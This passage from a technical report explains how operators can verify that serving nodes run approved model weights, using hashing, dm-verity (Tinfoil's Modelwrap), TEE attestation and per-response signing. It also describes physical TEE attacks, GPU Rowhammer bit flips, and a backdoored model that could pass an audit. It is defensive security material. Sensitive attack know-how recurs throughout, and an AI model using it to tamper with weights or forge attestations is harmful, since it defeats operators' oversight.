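This comparison also overstates the GPU's advantage. Gan and Ghodsi's baseline hashes the model sequentially, although their test machine had 64 cores. If 32 cores each hashed a separate part of the model at 2 GB per second, they would reach 64 GB per second, and the GPU would be less than twice as fast. Gan and Ghodsi's largest Merkle-tree speedup, 269 times, was for SHA-3, another hash function. Modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256, which make them much harder to beat at computing that hash.

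Spoczynski and Melara's CPU estimates aren't consistent with one another either. They calculate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. At that speed, a 100 GB model would take 36 to 72 seconds, but they estimate several minutes.

### What hashing costs a fleet

If each node loads 1 TB of weights and one CPU core hashes 2 GB per second, a single core needs 500 seconds to hash them. With 32 cores, hashing takes about 16 seconds if storage can deliver 64 GB per second. When the loader hashes the data as it arrives, hashing delays the start only if it is slower than loading.

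The table shows how long it takes to load and check the weights at typical speeds. It excludes everything else a server does at startup.

| Where the weights come from | Speed per node | Loading only | With one hashing core | With 32 hashing cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared storage that delivers 1 TB/s to 1,000 nodes | 1 GB/s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s | 1,000 s |
| One local solid-state drive | 7 GB/s | 143 s | 500 s | 143 s |
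| A 100-gigabit network link | 12.5 GB/s | 80 s | 500 s | 80 s |
| Eight local solid-state drives | 56 GB/s | 18 s | 500 s | 18 s |
| Host memory | 100 GB/s | 10 s | 500 s | 16 s |

When 1,000 nodes restart at once from shared storage, the storage limits loading speed, and one core could hash the weights twice as fast as they arrive. With faster storage, a single core becomes the bottleneck, but hashing on 32 cores adds no delay unless the weights are already in host memory, in which case it adds about six seconds.

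The nodes hash their own copies in parallel, so checking 1,000 nodes takes no longer than checking one. The total work is about 139 core-hours, which is trivial for a fleet of this size. Idle GPUs cost far more. If every node has eight GPUs and a 100-gigabit link, using one hashing core instead of 32 delays each node by 420 seconds and wastes about 930 GPU-hours across the fleet. An operator that restarts 50 nodes at a time to keep the service running would wait an extra 2 hours and 20 minutes for the whole restart.

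Manifests commonly have a single SHA-256 digest for each file, which limits the loader to one core per file and can make hashing slow even on a machine with many cores. If the weights are in two 500 GB files, the check takes 250 seconds however many cores are free. Splitting the files into 1 GB shards, as the OMS library can, removes this limit.

Checking the files before loading them also means reading them twice. With one local drive, the check takes 143 seconds and the load takes another 143, unless the server has enough spare memory to keep the whole model from the first read. Sigstore's add-on for Kubernetes works in this order. Hashing during the load is faster, and safer because it reads the files only once.

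GPU hashing is most useful when the weights arrive quickly or bypass the CPU. A six-second delay would matter on a platform that keeps several models in host memory and switches between them. Eight GPUs, each hashing 100 GB per second, could check 1 TB in just over a second. A well-written CPU check is probably enough for a fleet that loads from ordinary disks and restarts every few weeks.

### When one node's digest fails

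When a node fails the check, the loader should exit with an error and the load balancer should send the node no traffic. A fleet of 1,000 nodes can easily spare one. If the loader only logged a warning and continued, a tampered node would go on answering users.

Hugging Face's error message advises users to force a new download, which replaces the old file. That makes sense when a full disk caused the error, but after an attack it would destroy evidence. A fleet operator should first set aside the failed file and the logs showing who had access to the machine, then download a fresh copy to a different location.

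If the manifest has a digest for each shard and one shard out of 1,000 fails, the operator can quickly identify it and compare only that shard, byte by byte, with the reference copy. A single flipped bit suggests faulty hardware, a missing end suggests an interrupted download, and changes confined to a few neurons' weights suggest sabotage. If the shard passes on a second read, the fault may be in memory or in the transfer, but an attacker who controls the disk could also have put the approved data back. The operator should therefore run the comparison on another machine.

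After an apparent hardware fault, the operator can let the node rejoin once a fresh copy of the weights passes the check, but should take the machine out of service if it fails again. After apparent sabotage, the operator should rebuild the node, replace its credentials and check every other node that the same account could reach.

The operator also needs to find out whether the node served users from the bad file before the check failed. If the node last passed three weeks ago, the file could have changed at any time since. Weights already in memory would not have changed with the file, but any restart that skipped the check could have loaded the altered version.

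The number of failures helps locate the problem. One failed node suggests a local fault, while failures throughout a region suggest a bad copy in that region's storage. If every node fails, the most likely cause is a mistake in the manifest or the release. When failures are regional or fleet-wide, the operator should pause further restarts, because nodes still running the approved model can keep serving while engineers investigate.

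Strict checking gives attackers another way to cause an outage. An attacker who can corrupt the stored files or the manifest, but can't forge a signature, can still prevent servers from starting. Restarting servers in small batches and stopping after the first few failures limits the damage. Engineers under pressure may want to turn off the check to restore service, which could be what the attacker wants. Reverting to a previously approved model restores service with the check still on.

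## Tying weights to an attested server: Tinfoil's Modelwrap

A loader that hashes the weights helps only if the server runs it, and an intruder who controls the server can replace the loader. Remote attestation can show which software a server started with, but the server reads the weights from disk afterwards, so two servers can produce identical measurements and serve different models.

Tinfoil, which hosts open-weight models in TEEs, built Modelwrap to close this gap. Tinfoil (2026) gives the example of a provider that silently switches to a quantized version or a smaller context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) depending on traffic. Modelwrap includes in the launch measurement both the digest of the approved weights and the code that checks every later disk read against that digest. The hardware still measures the server only at startup, but that measurement now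 identifies the only weights the server will accept from disk.

### From a pinned download to a checked read

The process has five steps:

1. The operator names a Hugging Face model and a commit, which identifies one exact version of its files. Modelwrap downloads that version, compares the files with Hugging Face's checksums and puts them in a fixed folder layout.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into a single disk image in EROFS, a Linux file system for data that never changes.
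3. It divides the image into 4 KB blocks, computes a Merkle tree over them and stores the tree after the data.
4. The operator puts the tree's root digest on the kernel command line, the settings that the kernel receives at startup. The hardware includes these settings in the launch measurement.
5. The server starts and opens the image through dm-verity, a part of the Linux kernel that checks each block against the tree whenever a program reads it from disk.

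Suppose the host changes one weight in the image after the server has started. When vLLM, the serving engine, reads that part of the file, dm-verity fetches the block, hashes it and follows the tree up to the root. The digests don't match, so dm-verity returns an error instead of the data and the model fails to load. Editing the tree as well doesn't help the host, because a read fails unless the hashes verify all the way up to the root, according to the Linux kernel documentation. Whoever sets up dm-verity must authenticate the root digest, and here the launch measurement does this.

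vLLM needs no changes, since the checking happens below it, in the kernel. The bytes that dm-verity checks are also the bytes it delivers, into memory that the host is meant to be unable to alter. This closes the check-to-use gap between disk and memory.

The dm-verity option `check_at_most_once` would reopen that gap. It makes the kernel check each block only on the first read from disk, which saves work on slow machines. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this detects tampering that happened while the system was off, but not tampering while it is running. A malicious host could return the right block on the first read and a different one later.

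Tinfoil has added a link to the chain since it first described the design. It now stores the root digest in a configuration file and puts that file's SHA-256 digest on the command line. The server checks the file against this digest at startup, before opening the weights. The file also lists the software containers and vLLM launch options, so the measurement covers those too.

The server also must not rely on the disk for the settings used to check it. The hash tree in a dm-verity image normally begins with a header that gives the hash function, block sizes and salt (a value mixed into every hash). According to Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026), the documentation for a July version of the tool, Modelwrap writes this header but ignores it when opening the image. It fixes the hash function and block sizes in its own code, takes the data size from the attested configuration, and derives the salt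 from the model's name and commit.

This precaution addresses a real type of attack. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) describes eight systems that relied on unprotected headers on encrypted disks. An attacker with access to the disk could edit the header to make the system use a cipher that does nothing, then read its secrets or change anything on the disk. The developers fixed the flaws that Trail of Bits reported to them before publication.

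Operating systems already used dm-verity in this way. Android has used it since 2013 to check the system partition on phones. CLIP OS, a security-hardened Linux system, also puts a dm-verity root digest on the kernel command line. Its *Boot chain and integrity guarantees* explains that a signature covers the command line along with the kernel. Those designs keep a device from starting with altered software. Modelwrap adds attestation, so a remote customer can also learn which root digest the server is using.

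### The tree for a 554 GB model

Tinfoil reports figures for a 554-billion-byte image of Kimi K2, a large open-weight model. The image contains about 135 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, and their 32-byte digests take up about 4.33 GB. Each 4 KB block of the tree holds 128 digests, so each level is 128 times smaller than the one below it.

| Level | 4 KB blocks | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and other model files | 135,253,907 | 554 GB |
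| Digests of those blocks | 1,056,672 | 4.33 GB |
| Second level of the tree | 8,256 | 34 MB |
| Third level | 65 | 266 KB |
| Top block | 1 | 4 KB |

The root digest is the hash of the top block. The tree's four levels total 4.36 GB, or 0.79% of the image, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured. This ratio is almost the same for a model of any size because it depends mainly on the size of a digest (32 bytes) divided by the size of a block (4,096 bytes). A binary tree would take about twice as much space because it would have nearly as many digests above the bottom level as in it.

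To check one block in isolation, the kernel hashes that block and one block from each level of the hash tree, 20 KB in all. Loading a whole model takes much less hashing per block because neighboring blocks share the same path through the tree. If the kernel reuses the hash blocks it has already checked, loading all of Kimi K2 requires less than 1% more hashing than the data alone would.

### Build and loading times

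Tinfoil reports that packing the 549 MB Gemma 3 270M took 5 seconds, the 183 GB GPT-OSS-120B took 4 minutes 5 seconds, and Kimi K2 took 13 minutes 25 seconds. The two larger builds ran at about 0.7 GB per second. At that speed, a two-terabyte model would take around 48 minutes to pack, but the operator only has to build the image once per version.

Tinfoil found that reading all the model's files from a fast solid-state drive took about 80% longer with verification. It measured the worst case, in which none of the data was already in memory and dm-verity had to check every block. At 7 GB per second, Kimi K2 would load in 79 seconds without verification and about 142 seconds with it. If 1,000 servers with eight GPUs each restarted, the extra minute would waste about 140 GPU-hours. Once the weights are in GPU memory, the model runs at full speed.

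These are the vendor's figures, and nobody appears to have published an independent benchmark. Anyone can check the storage figure with the arithmetic above, but loading times depend on the drive, the processor and how well the kernel spreads the hashing across cores.

A newer kernel should make verification faster. Biggers (2025), in *[PATCH 4/4] dm-verity* proposed a change that hashes data blocks in pairs, and measured roughly 35% higher throughput for reads from disk. He cautioned that the measurement "jumps around a lot". Tinfoil plans to adopt Linux 6.19 and expects a similar gain from it. If the full 35% carried over, loading Kimi K2 in the example would take about 105 seconds, a third longer than without verification.

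### What a client checks on each connection

In the Hacker News thread *How an inference provider can prove they're not serving a quantized model*, about Tinfoil's post, one commenter asked what would stop a provider from giving out the right digest and running something else. A digest sent by the provider would not prove what the provider is running, so the client relies on an attestation report signed by the processor.

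Tinfoil's client library performs the following checks before it sends any data:

1. It fetches the server's attestation report and verifies the signatures back to the processor maker's root certificate, a copy of which comes with the library.
2. It fetches the expected measurement in a Sigstore bundle, and verifies that the expected GitHub repository's automated build signed it and that the public log contains it.
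3. It compares the two measurements.
4. It opens an encrypted connection and confirms that the server's public key is the one in the attestation report, so that the connection ends inside the TEE.

If a check fails, the library does not connect. The same report covers the GPUs indirectly, because the server checks each GPU's own attestation during startup and stops if any of them fails.

The server that customers of Tinfoil's inference service connect to, and that passes these checks, is a router. It runs in its own TEE and forwards each request to a separate model server. The router checks each model server's attestation before using the server and periodically afterward. Its program includes a fixed list matching each model to its GitHub repository, so Tinfoil cannot send requests for one model to another model's repository without changing the router's measurement.

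Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* goes further and claims that the attestation covers the mapping from a model's name to its weights. According to Tinfoil's architecture documentation, however, the router looks up the latest release in the model's repository and accepts servers that match it. Tinfoil could release different weights under the same name, and the router would accept servers running them while its own measurement stayed the same. The new release would be public and logged, but an ordinary client would connect as before.

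This rule does protect against replay. If Tinfoil replaces a faulty model, the router stops using servers that still run the old release, because they no longer match the latest one.

To detect new releases, a customer can check the router and then read its published list of model servers over the same connection. The list gives each model's repository, release and expected measurement, and every response includes the name of the server that produced it. Tinfoil is also testing release pinning, which lets a client require a particular version or digest. Pinning the router fixes its code, but the router would presumably still accept the newest release of the model. Pinning the model server itself requires a direct connection, and Tinfoil warns that its model servers may not be reachable from every network.

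### Checking a public model

For an open-weight model, anyone can recompute the root digest. Tinfoil's *Model weights* shows the configuration entry for Google's Gemma 4 31B, which consists of the Hugging Face commit, the root digest, the data size (62,578,683,904 bytes) and an identifier. An auditor runs Modelwrap on the same commit and compares the resulting root digest with the one in the configuration. The attestation ties that configuration to a running server.

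The comparison works only if two people who pack the same files get exactly the same image. The root digest covers the layout of the file system as well as the weights, so a different version of the packing tool could produce a different digest for an identical model. Modelwrap runs inside a container with fixed versions of its tools and derives the salt and identifiers from the model's name and commit. Tinfoil also numbers its packing formats and freezes each one, so an auditor can rebuild an old image after the tool has changed.

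An auditor of Kimi K2 has to download and pack more than half a terabyte, which is too much work to repeat on each connection. One auditor can do it for everyone, but the other customers then have to trust the result that auditor publishes.

A match shows that the server uses the files at that Hugging Face commit, but the auditor still needs the developer's signature to confirm who vouched for them. The commit may also belong to a quantized version of the model, in which case the auditor would see that repository's name in the configuration.

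### Private weights

A company with its own fine-tuned model can build the image itself and put the root digest in the server's configuration. Its users can't recompute the digest because they don't have the weights, but they can see whether it changes. If the digest is the same in March and June, the server was reading the same weights both times. To learn anything about the model, users need someone they trust to examine it and publish its root digest.

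If the company also wants to hide the weights from Tinfoil, Modelwrap encrypts the image with a key that the company gives only to the attested server. The server decrypts each block before dm-verity checks it. This order matters because the disk encryption, AES-XTS, hides data but doesn't detect changes. If the host altered the encrypted image, the altered part would decrypt to garbage and dm-verity would reject it. Modelwrap derives the encryption key partly from the root digest, so each image gets its own key even if the company uses one master key for all its models.

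### Other ways to bind weights to a server

An operator could instead build the weights into the virtual machine's disk image. Tinfoil considers this equally secure but less flexible, because most of the image is the same for every model. With the weights built in, an operator serving ten 500 GB models would have to rebuild and distribute 5 TB of images to fix a bug in the operating system. With Modelwrap, it replaces one small system image and keeps the ten model images, although each server's measurement still changes.

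In NVIDIA's reference design for protecting a model provider's private weights, the encrypted files can be inside the machine image or on separate encrypted storage, and the server gets the keys only if its measurements are approved (*CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*). This controls which servers can read the weights, but the operator still needs a digest to show which weights each server read.

The Coalition for Secure AI describes an integrity claim as a statement by a named party that a model has a particular digest. Signing the files, as OMS does, shows who made the model, which Modelwrap's root digest doesn't. But a program that verifies a signature after download checks the files only at that moment, and a malicious hypervisor can change them on disk before vLLM reads them. Tinfoil designed Modelwrap for this case. An operator can use both by verifying the developer's signature before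 building the Modelwrap image.

### Where the guarantee ends

dm-verity has no further role once it has delivered the data. vLLM then rearranges the weights and copies them to the GPUs, where a software bug, a faulty chip or a flipped bit in memory could change them. The server's attestation would still be valid, and reading the disk image again would test only the disk.

The serving software can also change the model's behavior without changing the stored weights. It might quantize the weights as it loads them, or quantize the key-value cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. Another Hacker News commenter preferred running the same benchmarks on several providers because this also catches such changes. Tinfoil's measurement covers vLLM's launch options, so using them to turn on either kind of quantization would require a new public release. However,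 the client library only confirms that the server matches a published release, so somebody still has to read the configuration to see whether quantization is on.

The kernel and the startup code need the same scrutiny, because an attacker may be able to influence a server through data its measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a comparable system that Meta built to process WhatsApp messages in TEEs. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 completely and four partially, and chose not to fix the other eight, which were minor.

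Two of the flaws would have been especially serious for a system like Modelwrap, because either could let an attacker change the weights after dm-verity had verified them while the attestation still looked valid. Meta's server loaded settings after the hardware had taken its measurement, and an insider could use one of them to run extra code inside the TEE. The hypervisor could also supply false tables describing the machine's hardware, including invented devices with access to protected memory.

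The auditors also found that an attacker who broke into one TEE could save its attestation report and keys and reuse them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed this by including a random number from the client in each report. Tinfoil's documentation lists freshness checks as a feature of a new attestation version that is still in beta. The WhatsApp audit didn't examine Tinfoil's system, so it shows which mistakes to look for but not whether Tinfoil made them.

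An attacker could also release malicious code through Tinfoil's normal release process. Tinfoil requires a reviewed pull request for changes to production branches and strong two-factor login for its staff. Its FAQ suggests that if someone took over a developer's account and did this, clients would reject the malicious code until they upgraded. But the client library fetches the expected measurements from GitHub and Sigstore at connection time, so a client without a pinned release would probably accept anything the normal build produced. The public log would record the malicious release, but someone would have to notice it there.

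These protections apply only to customers whose client performs the checks. Tinfoil warns that direct calls to its web interface skip them, as do third-party programs that don't verify attestation. Customers who skipped the checks can look for evidence later, because every server embeds a digest of its attestation report in its web certificate, and public logs record those certificates. Tinfoil doesn't offer a supported tool for reconstructing the check from these records.

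The whole chain also depends on the security of the hardware. Tinfoil acknowledges that researchers with physical access to machines have extracted keys from AMD's TEEs and forged attestations for Intel's.

### Independent review

Modelwrap does not appear to have a published independent audit. Tinfoil has completed a SOC 2 Type II examination, in which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls over a period of time, but that isn't a review of the cryptographic design. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes joint work with the Tinfoil community, so Red Hat is a partner, not an independent reviewer.

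Similar systems have had such reviews, including the WhatsApp audit and zkSecurity's review of dstack, which runs software in protected virtual machines. The zkSecurity reviewers checked whether other people could reproduce the builds, whether the measurements captured the right events at the right time, what dm-verity did during startup, and how the machine's host could attack it. Tinfoil publishes its security-critical code, so outsiders could review Modelwrap in the same way. Rebuilding a model image tests only the root digest, so a reviewer would also have to examine the startup process, where Trail of Bits found the unmeasured settings and hardware tables in Meta's system.

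## Attesting closed weights: Anthropic's confidential inference paper

An auditor can recompute Tinfoil's root digest because the weights are public. Outsiders can't do this when a company keeps its weights secret, and the company often runs those weights on a cloud provider's machines. *Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design for this situation. The paper is mostly about theft, but the design also blocks a good deal of tampering.

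### The parties and the loader

The design involves a model owner who wants to hide the weights, a user who wants to hide prompts and answers, and a service provider who wants to show that its machines expose neither. Each party treats the others as possible attackers, so the model owner encrypts the weights before putting them in the provider's storage.

The provider's software starts a protected program, the loader, inside a TEE and passes data to it through one fixed channel. A key service checks the loader's measurement against its approved list. If the measurement is on the list, the loader receives the key, decrypts the weights and runs the model.

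Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a version of confidential inference that Anthropic was building for itself. Most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, so engineers can change it often. The loader runs in a small separate virtual machine and looks to the other software like an accelerator. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code first.

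The model owner also has to decide where to put the key service. The cloud provider's own service is the easiest to use, but it leaves the weights exposed to a stolen administrator account. A service on the owner's machine avoids that problem, but the owner then has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. The key service can also run inside the TEE, so the key never leaves protected memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's report as requiring this for its two highest security levels. This is difficult because some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key.

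### How encryption also detects tampering

Among the algorithms such systems use, Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention AES-GCM, a form of authenticated encryption, which hides data and also detects changes to it. It takes a secret key K, a number N that must never repeat under that key, a label A that stays readable, and the data P. It produces the encrypted data C and a 16-byte tag T:

(C, T) = Encrypt(K, N, A, P)

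To decrypt, the loader recomputes the tag from K, N, A and C, and rejects the data if the result differs from T. An attacker who edits C without knowing K has to guess the new tag. With one-gigabyte pieces, each guess has less than one chance in 2^100 of succeeding.

The label matters because AES-GCM can encrypt only about 64 GB at a time, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 30 pieces. If every piece had the same label, an attacker could swap two pieces and both would still pass the tag check. A label that contains the model's name, its version, the piece's position and the total number of pieces prevents this.

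Key release also makes the check hard to skip. If an intruder edits the loader, its measurement changes, so the key service withholds the key and the node cannot read the approved model. The intruder could still answer users with a different, unencrypted model loaded on that node. To prevent this, the load balancer or the customer also has to require an attestation.

Anyone who can encrypt under the right key can also replace the model. Many systems encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt the data key with a master key held by the key service. An intruder with permission to encrypt with the master key could generate a new data key, encrypt tampered weights with it, encrypt the new key with the master key, and replace both stored files. The attested loader would accept them. The operator can reserve that permission for its release service or have the loader check the developer's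 signature after decryption. Red Hat describes a process that both encrypts and signs the weights before publishing them.

If each version has its own key, the key service can also enforce a minimum version by no longer releasing keys for withdrawn versions.

The list of approved loaders needs the same upkeep. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start an old loader with a known flaw, wait for it to receive the key, and then take it over. If the key service still accepts that loader's measurement, the attacker can steal the weights or change them in memory.

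### Combining evidence from the CPU and the GPU

The model runs on GPUs, but a program on the CPU starts their work and handles the unencrypted weights. For this reason, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) says the CPU needs protection too, even when the GPU is an NVIDIA H100, the first to support confidential computing.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how CPU and GPU protections work together on Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Intel TDX protects a virtual machine from the host. The GPU starts in a confidential mode, and the hardware encrypts the links between CPU and GPU and among GPUs. A remote verifier receives a signed report from each side. The GPU releases the keys for the encrypted session only after its attestation passes.

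| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| CPU report | Intel or AMD | Firmware, kernel, startup settings and whether the host can debug the virtual machine |
| GPU report | NVIDIA | A genuine GPU, its firmware and driver, secure boot, and whether debug mode is off |
| Weight digest | The measured server program | The weights that the program loaded |

The GPU treats the weights as ordinary data, so its measurements are the same whichever model it runs. The signed report contains evidence about the weights only if software computes their digest and adds it. A verifier can trust that digest because the CPU report identifies the program that computed it.

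Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement, in which the accelerator obtains the key and the CPU only passes along encrypted data. The host programs would then not need a TEE, but the accelerator would have to prove its own state to the key service.

### Cohere's deployment

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, documents a working system called Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, on AMD machines a proxy program on the customer's side does the following:

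1. It asks the deployment for its public encryption key and sends a fresh random number.
2. It receives the key along with CPU and GPU evidence that answers the random number.
3. It checks the CPU evidence against AMD's certificates and has NVIDIA's attestation service compare the GPU's measurements with reference values.
4. It compares the results with a policy that Cohere signs and publishes.
5. It confirms that the evidence covers the public key, then uses the key to encrypt the request.

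On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the evidence and issues a token valid for a few minutes. If any check fails, the proxy sends nothing. Each response comes with a certificate that the customer's software can check.

Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* lists the fields in the evidence: the GPU's secure boot, debug mode, firmware and driver, and each stage of the server's startup. It doesn't list a digest of the weights, though the measured configuration could contain one. With the documented evidence, a customer can confirm that genuine hardware is running the approved software, but not that the model is the same one as last month.

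Outdated firmware on an Intel machine produces a warning instead of a failure, so a customer with strict requirements has to check the result for warnings. Cohere's app also shows a green shield, but Cohere cautions that it is informational and isn't tied to the customer's connection.

### Large providers

By late 2026 the large cloud companies were renting out the parts for such a system. MIRI, an AI safety research institute, lists Google, Azure and Tencent among the companies that offer confidential virtual machines in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google announced confidential H100 servers in May 2025.

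Fewer large companies serve their own models this way. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too heavy for its devices, which send data only to servers that attest to running publicly logged software. Meta built the WhatsApp system that Trail of Bits audited. In November 2025, Google announced Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's own chips. All three companies present these systems mainly as protection for users' data.

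Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced that attestation covers its main service. Anthropic said its 2025 work was at an early stage and that it was too soon to predict what features would come of it.

### Trusting a digest of weights nobody can see

A digest alone does not show a customer whether the hidden weights are any good. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) examines an extreme case in systems that use zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, similar to a digest, and sends a proof with every answer. The customer's check passes if there exist any weights that match the commitment and give that answer. A provider can therefore commit to weights that make the computation trivial, and its proofs still pass.

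The customer needs evidence that connects the digest to a tested model. A trusted auditor could supply it, but the developer would have to show the auditor the weights, its most valuable secret. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes running the tests inside a TEE so that nobody outside sees the weights. The similarly named *Attestable Audits* (2025) also used TEEs to verify AI safety benchmarks.

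Imamura's scheme joins two signed reports. An audit program inside a TEE takes the weights, computes their digest w, runs tests under a published configuration c, and gets a result v. The hardware then signs a report containing

H(w ‖ c ‖ v),

with H and ‖ as before. Later, the serving program computes a digest w′ of the weights it has loaded and puts w′ in its own attestation. The customer verifies both reports, confirms that the audit and serving programs match their public code, and checks that w = w′. If everything matches, the model now running is the one that got result v.

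If the developer tests a full-precision model and serves a quantized one, the digests differ and the check fails. One audit can cover any number of servers that load the same files.

For weights, this is still only a design. Imamura's prototype checks a Python script for syntax errors and security problems, and does not run a model. A developer could also run many audits and publish only the best results, so customers should specify in advance which tests they require. If a score varies randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 20 runs will be nearly two points too high on average.

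The published configuration might also help a developer train the model to pass the audit. A Lazarus backdoor barely affects ordinary benchmark scores, so a backdoored model could get a genuine audit certificate.

### Binding each response to the weights

An attestation at the start of a connection identifies the server the customer has reached, but it may not show which model produced a particular answer, because one service can route requests among several models. Two systems from 2026 address this by including the weight digest in a signed record of each answer.

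Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, hash the weights, including any adapter, once at startup. For each answer, the protected program hashes together the system prompt, the input, the model's measurement and the output, then signs the result along with a random number from the verifier. The record contains private inputs only as digests, so a regulator can check it without reading the inputs.

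Because a hardware signature for every answer would be slow, Duddu and He create a signing key inside the TEE, have the hardware attest to it once, and use it to sign later records. They also group records into a Merkle tree and sign only the root, so one signature covers many answers.

In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) apply the idea to AI agents that a regulator wants to observe before release. The record of each model call includes a hash of the weights, which the regulator compares with the hash of the model the developer claims to have used.

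Duddu and He tested models with seven to nine billion parameters on a single H100, a far smaller setup than a frontier deployment. Hashing the weights only at startup also leaves the check-to-use gap open while the server runs. If a fault changes a weight after startup, every later record will have a valid signature but a digest that no longer matches the weights in use.

### Physical attacks

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that let someone with physical access to a server defeat its TEE. The first two worked only on DDR4, an older generation of memory. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works on the newer DDR5 and so affects the latest protections from both Intel and AMD. It also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the CPU's TEE.

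The TEE.fail researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign false evidence. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged Intel report that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level despite containing nonsensical measurements.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD considers physical attacks outside the scope of its protections and plans no mitigations. Intel (2025) also considers them out of scope. The Hacker News reported no evidence of real-world use. *TEE Anchor* (2026) attributes TEE.fail and Battering RAM to how the processors encrypt memory, which only new hardware can change, and describes waiting for that hardware as unrealistic.

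How much this matters depends on who has access to the machine. A developer that rents servers in a guarded data center mainly has to worry about the cloud company's staff. A customer who suspects the operator of swapping models is in a much worse position, because the operator may own the hardware and can open it without time pressure. Imamura proposes having a neutral party host the audit, such as a cloud company with no stake in the result. The same reasoning applies to the servers that run the model.

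A forged report can also come from a chip that was never in the fleet. An attacker could buy one server, extract its key and impersonate an approved node from anywhere. A key service can counter this by accepting only chips on the operator's list of known machines. *TEE Anchor* proposes a related defense, in which both the chipmaker and an organization endorse the machine.

Physical security alone can't protect attestation keys on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which each chip derives those keys.

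### Trusted code, cost and unsupported chips

Everything inside the TEE can read or change the weights. That may include a Linux kernel, container software and libraries such as PyTorch. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any of them endangers the whole TEE, and they recommend removing everything the loader doesn't need. Anthropic's small loader follows this advice, while a design that puts an entire serving engine inside the virtual machine leaves far more code to review. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, its reference design doesn't protect against vulnerable inference code, a malicious machine image from the model provider or a compromised key administrator.

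Running a model in a TEE seems to slow it only modestly. Duddu and He cite earlier benchmarks that put the slowdown below 7%. At 7%, an operator with 1,000 servers would need about 75 more to handle the same traffic. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid trusting a chipmaker but are far slower. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system took about 71 to 93 times as long to prove a computation as an ordinary server takes to process the prompt.

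According to *FlashProve-Next*, TEE attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. But Google describes its Private AI Compute as a protected environment that includes TPUs, so the limitation may be in what outside customers can verify. Anthropic serves Claude on TPUs, Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, so a check that worked only on NVIDIA hardware would miss part of its fleet.

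For such chips, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching the accelerator to the CPU's TEE so that no other program can reach it. They acknowledge that this isn't fully secure, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. Anthropic's version attests to the loader's virtual machine and, for now, relies on cloud companies to secure the hypervisor and the building.

### Attestation inside one company

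For a company that already has the reference weights and controls every node in its fleet, the main benefit of attestation is evidence that doesn't depend on a node's own software. An intruder with administrator rights on 1,000 nodes could edit their loaders to report the correct digest, but the edited loaders would fail attestation at their next restart. Key release also catches accidental errors such as a missed update, because the outdated node can't load the model until someone fixes it.

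However, the same company writes the loader, approves its measurement and runs the key service. Attestation therefore changes what has to be guarded from 1,000 servers to a small list of approved measurements, which is easier to guard but needs the same two-person approval as a deployment gate's policy.

The system can also cause outages. If engineers release a new kernel and forget to approve its measurement, every node that restarts with it is locked out. A failed key service locks out the whole fleet. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a loader needs it, but that is impractical for a fleet that restarts servers every day. Engineers also lose debugging tools on protected machines, which makes ordinary faults harder to diagnose.

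A company that owns its data centers and only needs integrity should probably start with signed manifests and a digest check in the loader, which catch corrupted files and most tampering with much less work than attestation. Attestation makes more sense on rented machines, or where the company already needs it to protect the weights from theft. In those cases, checking integrity takes little extra work, since the company only has to use authenticated encryption, give each version its own key, and have the loader report the digest of the weights it loaded.

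## GPUHammer and GPUThor: flipping bits in GPU memory

Bit flips in accelerator memory can corrupt a model's weights after they have passed every digest, signature and attestation check. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that a program running on a GPU can flip bits in memory it has no permission to write to.

### How a memory cell loses its value

GPUs keep weights in dynamic memory (DRAM), which stores each bit as electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the hardware must refresh every row of cells many times a second by reading each value and writing it back at full charge. In GDDR6, the memory in many workstation cards, the hardware refreshes each row at least every 32 milliseconds.

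The hardware reads a value by opening the whole row that holds it, which makes the charge in neighboring rows leak slightly faster. If a program opens one row many thousands of times between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge to read as the opposite value. This is the Rowhammer effect, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described in 2014. Memory permissions don't prevent it, because the program only accesses its own data.

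The next refresh preserves the flipped bit, because it restores each cell to the value it currently holds. A flipped weight stays wrong until something overwrites it, which for a serving model usually happens at a restart.

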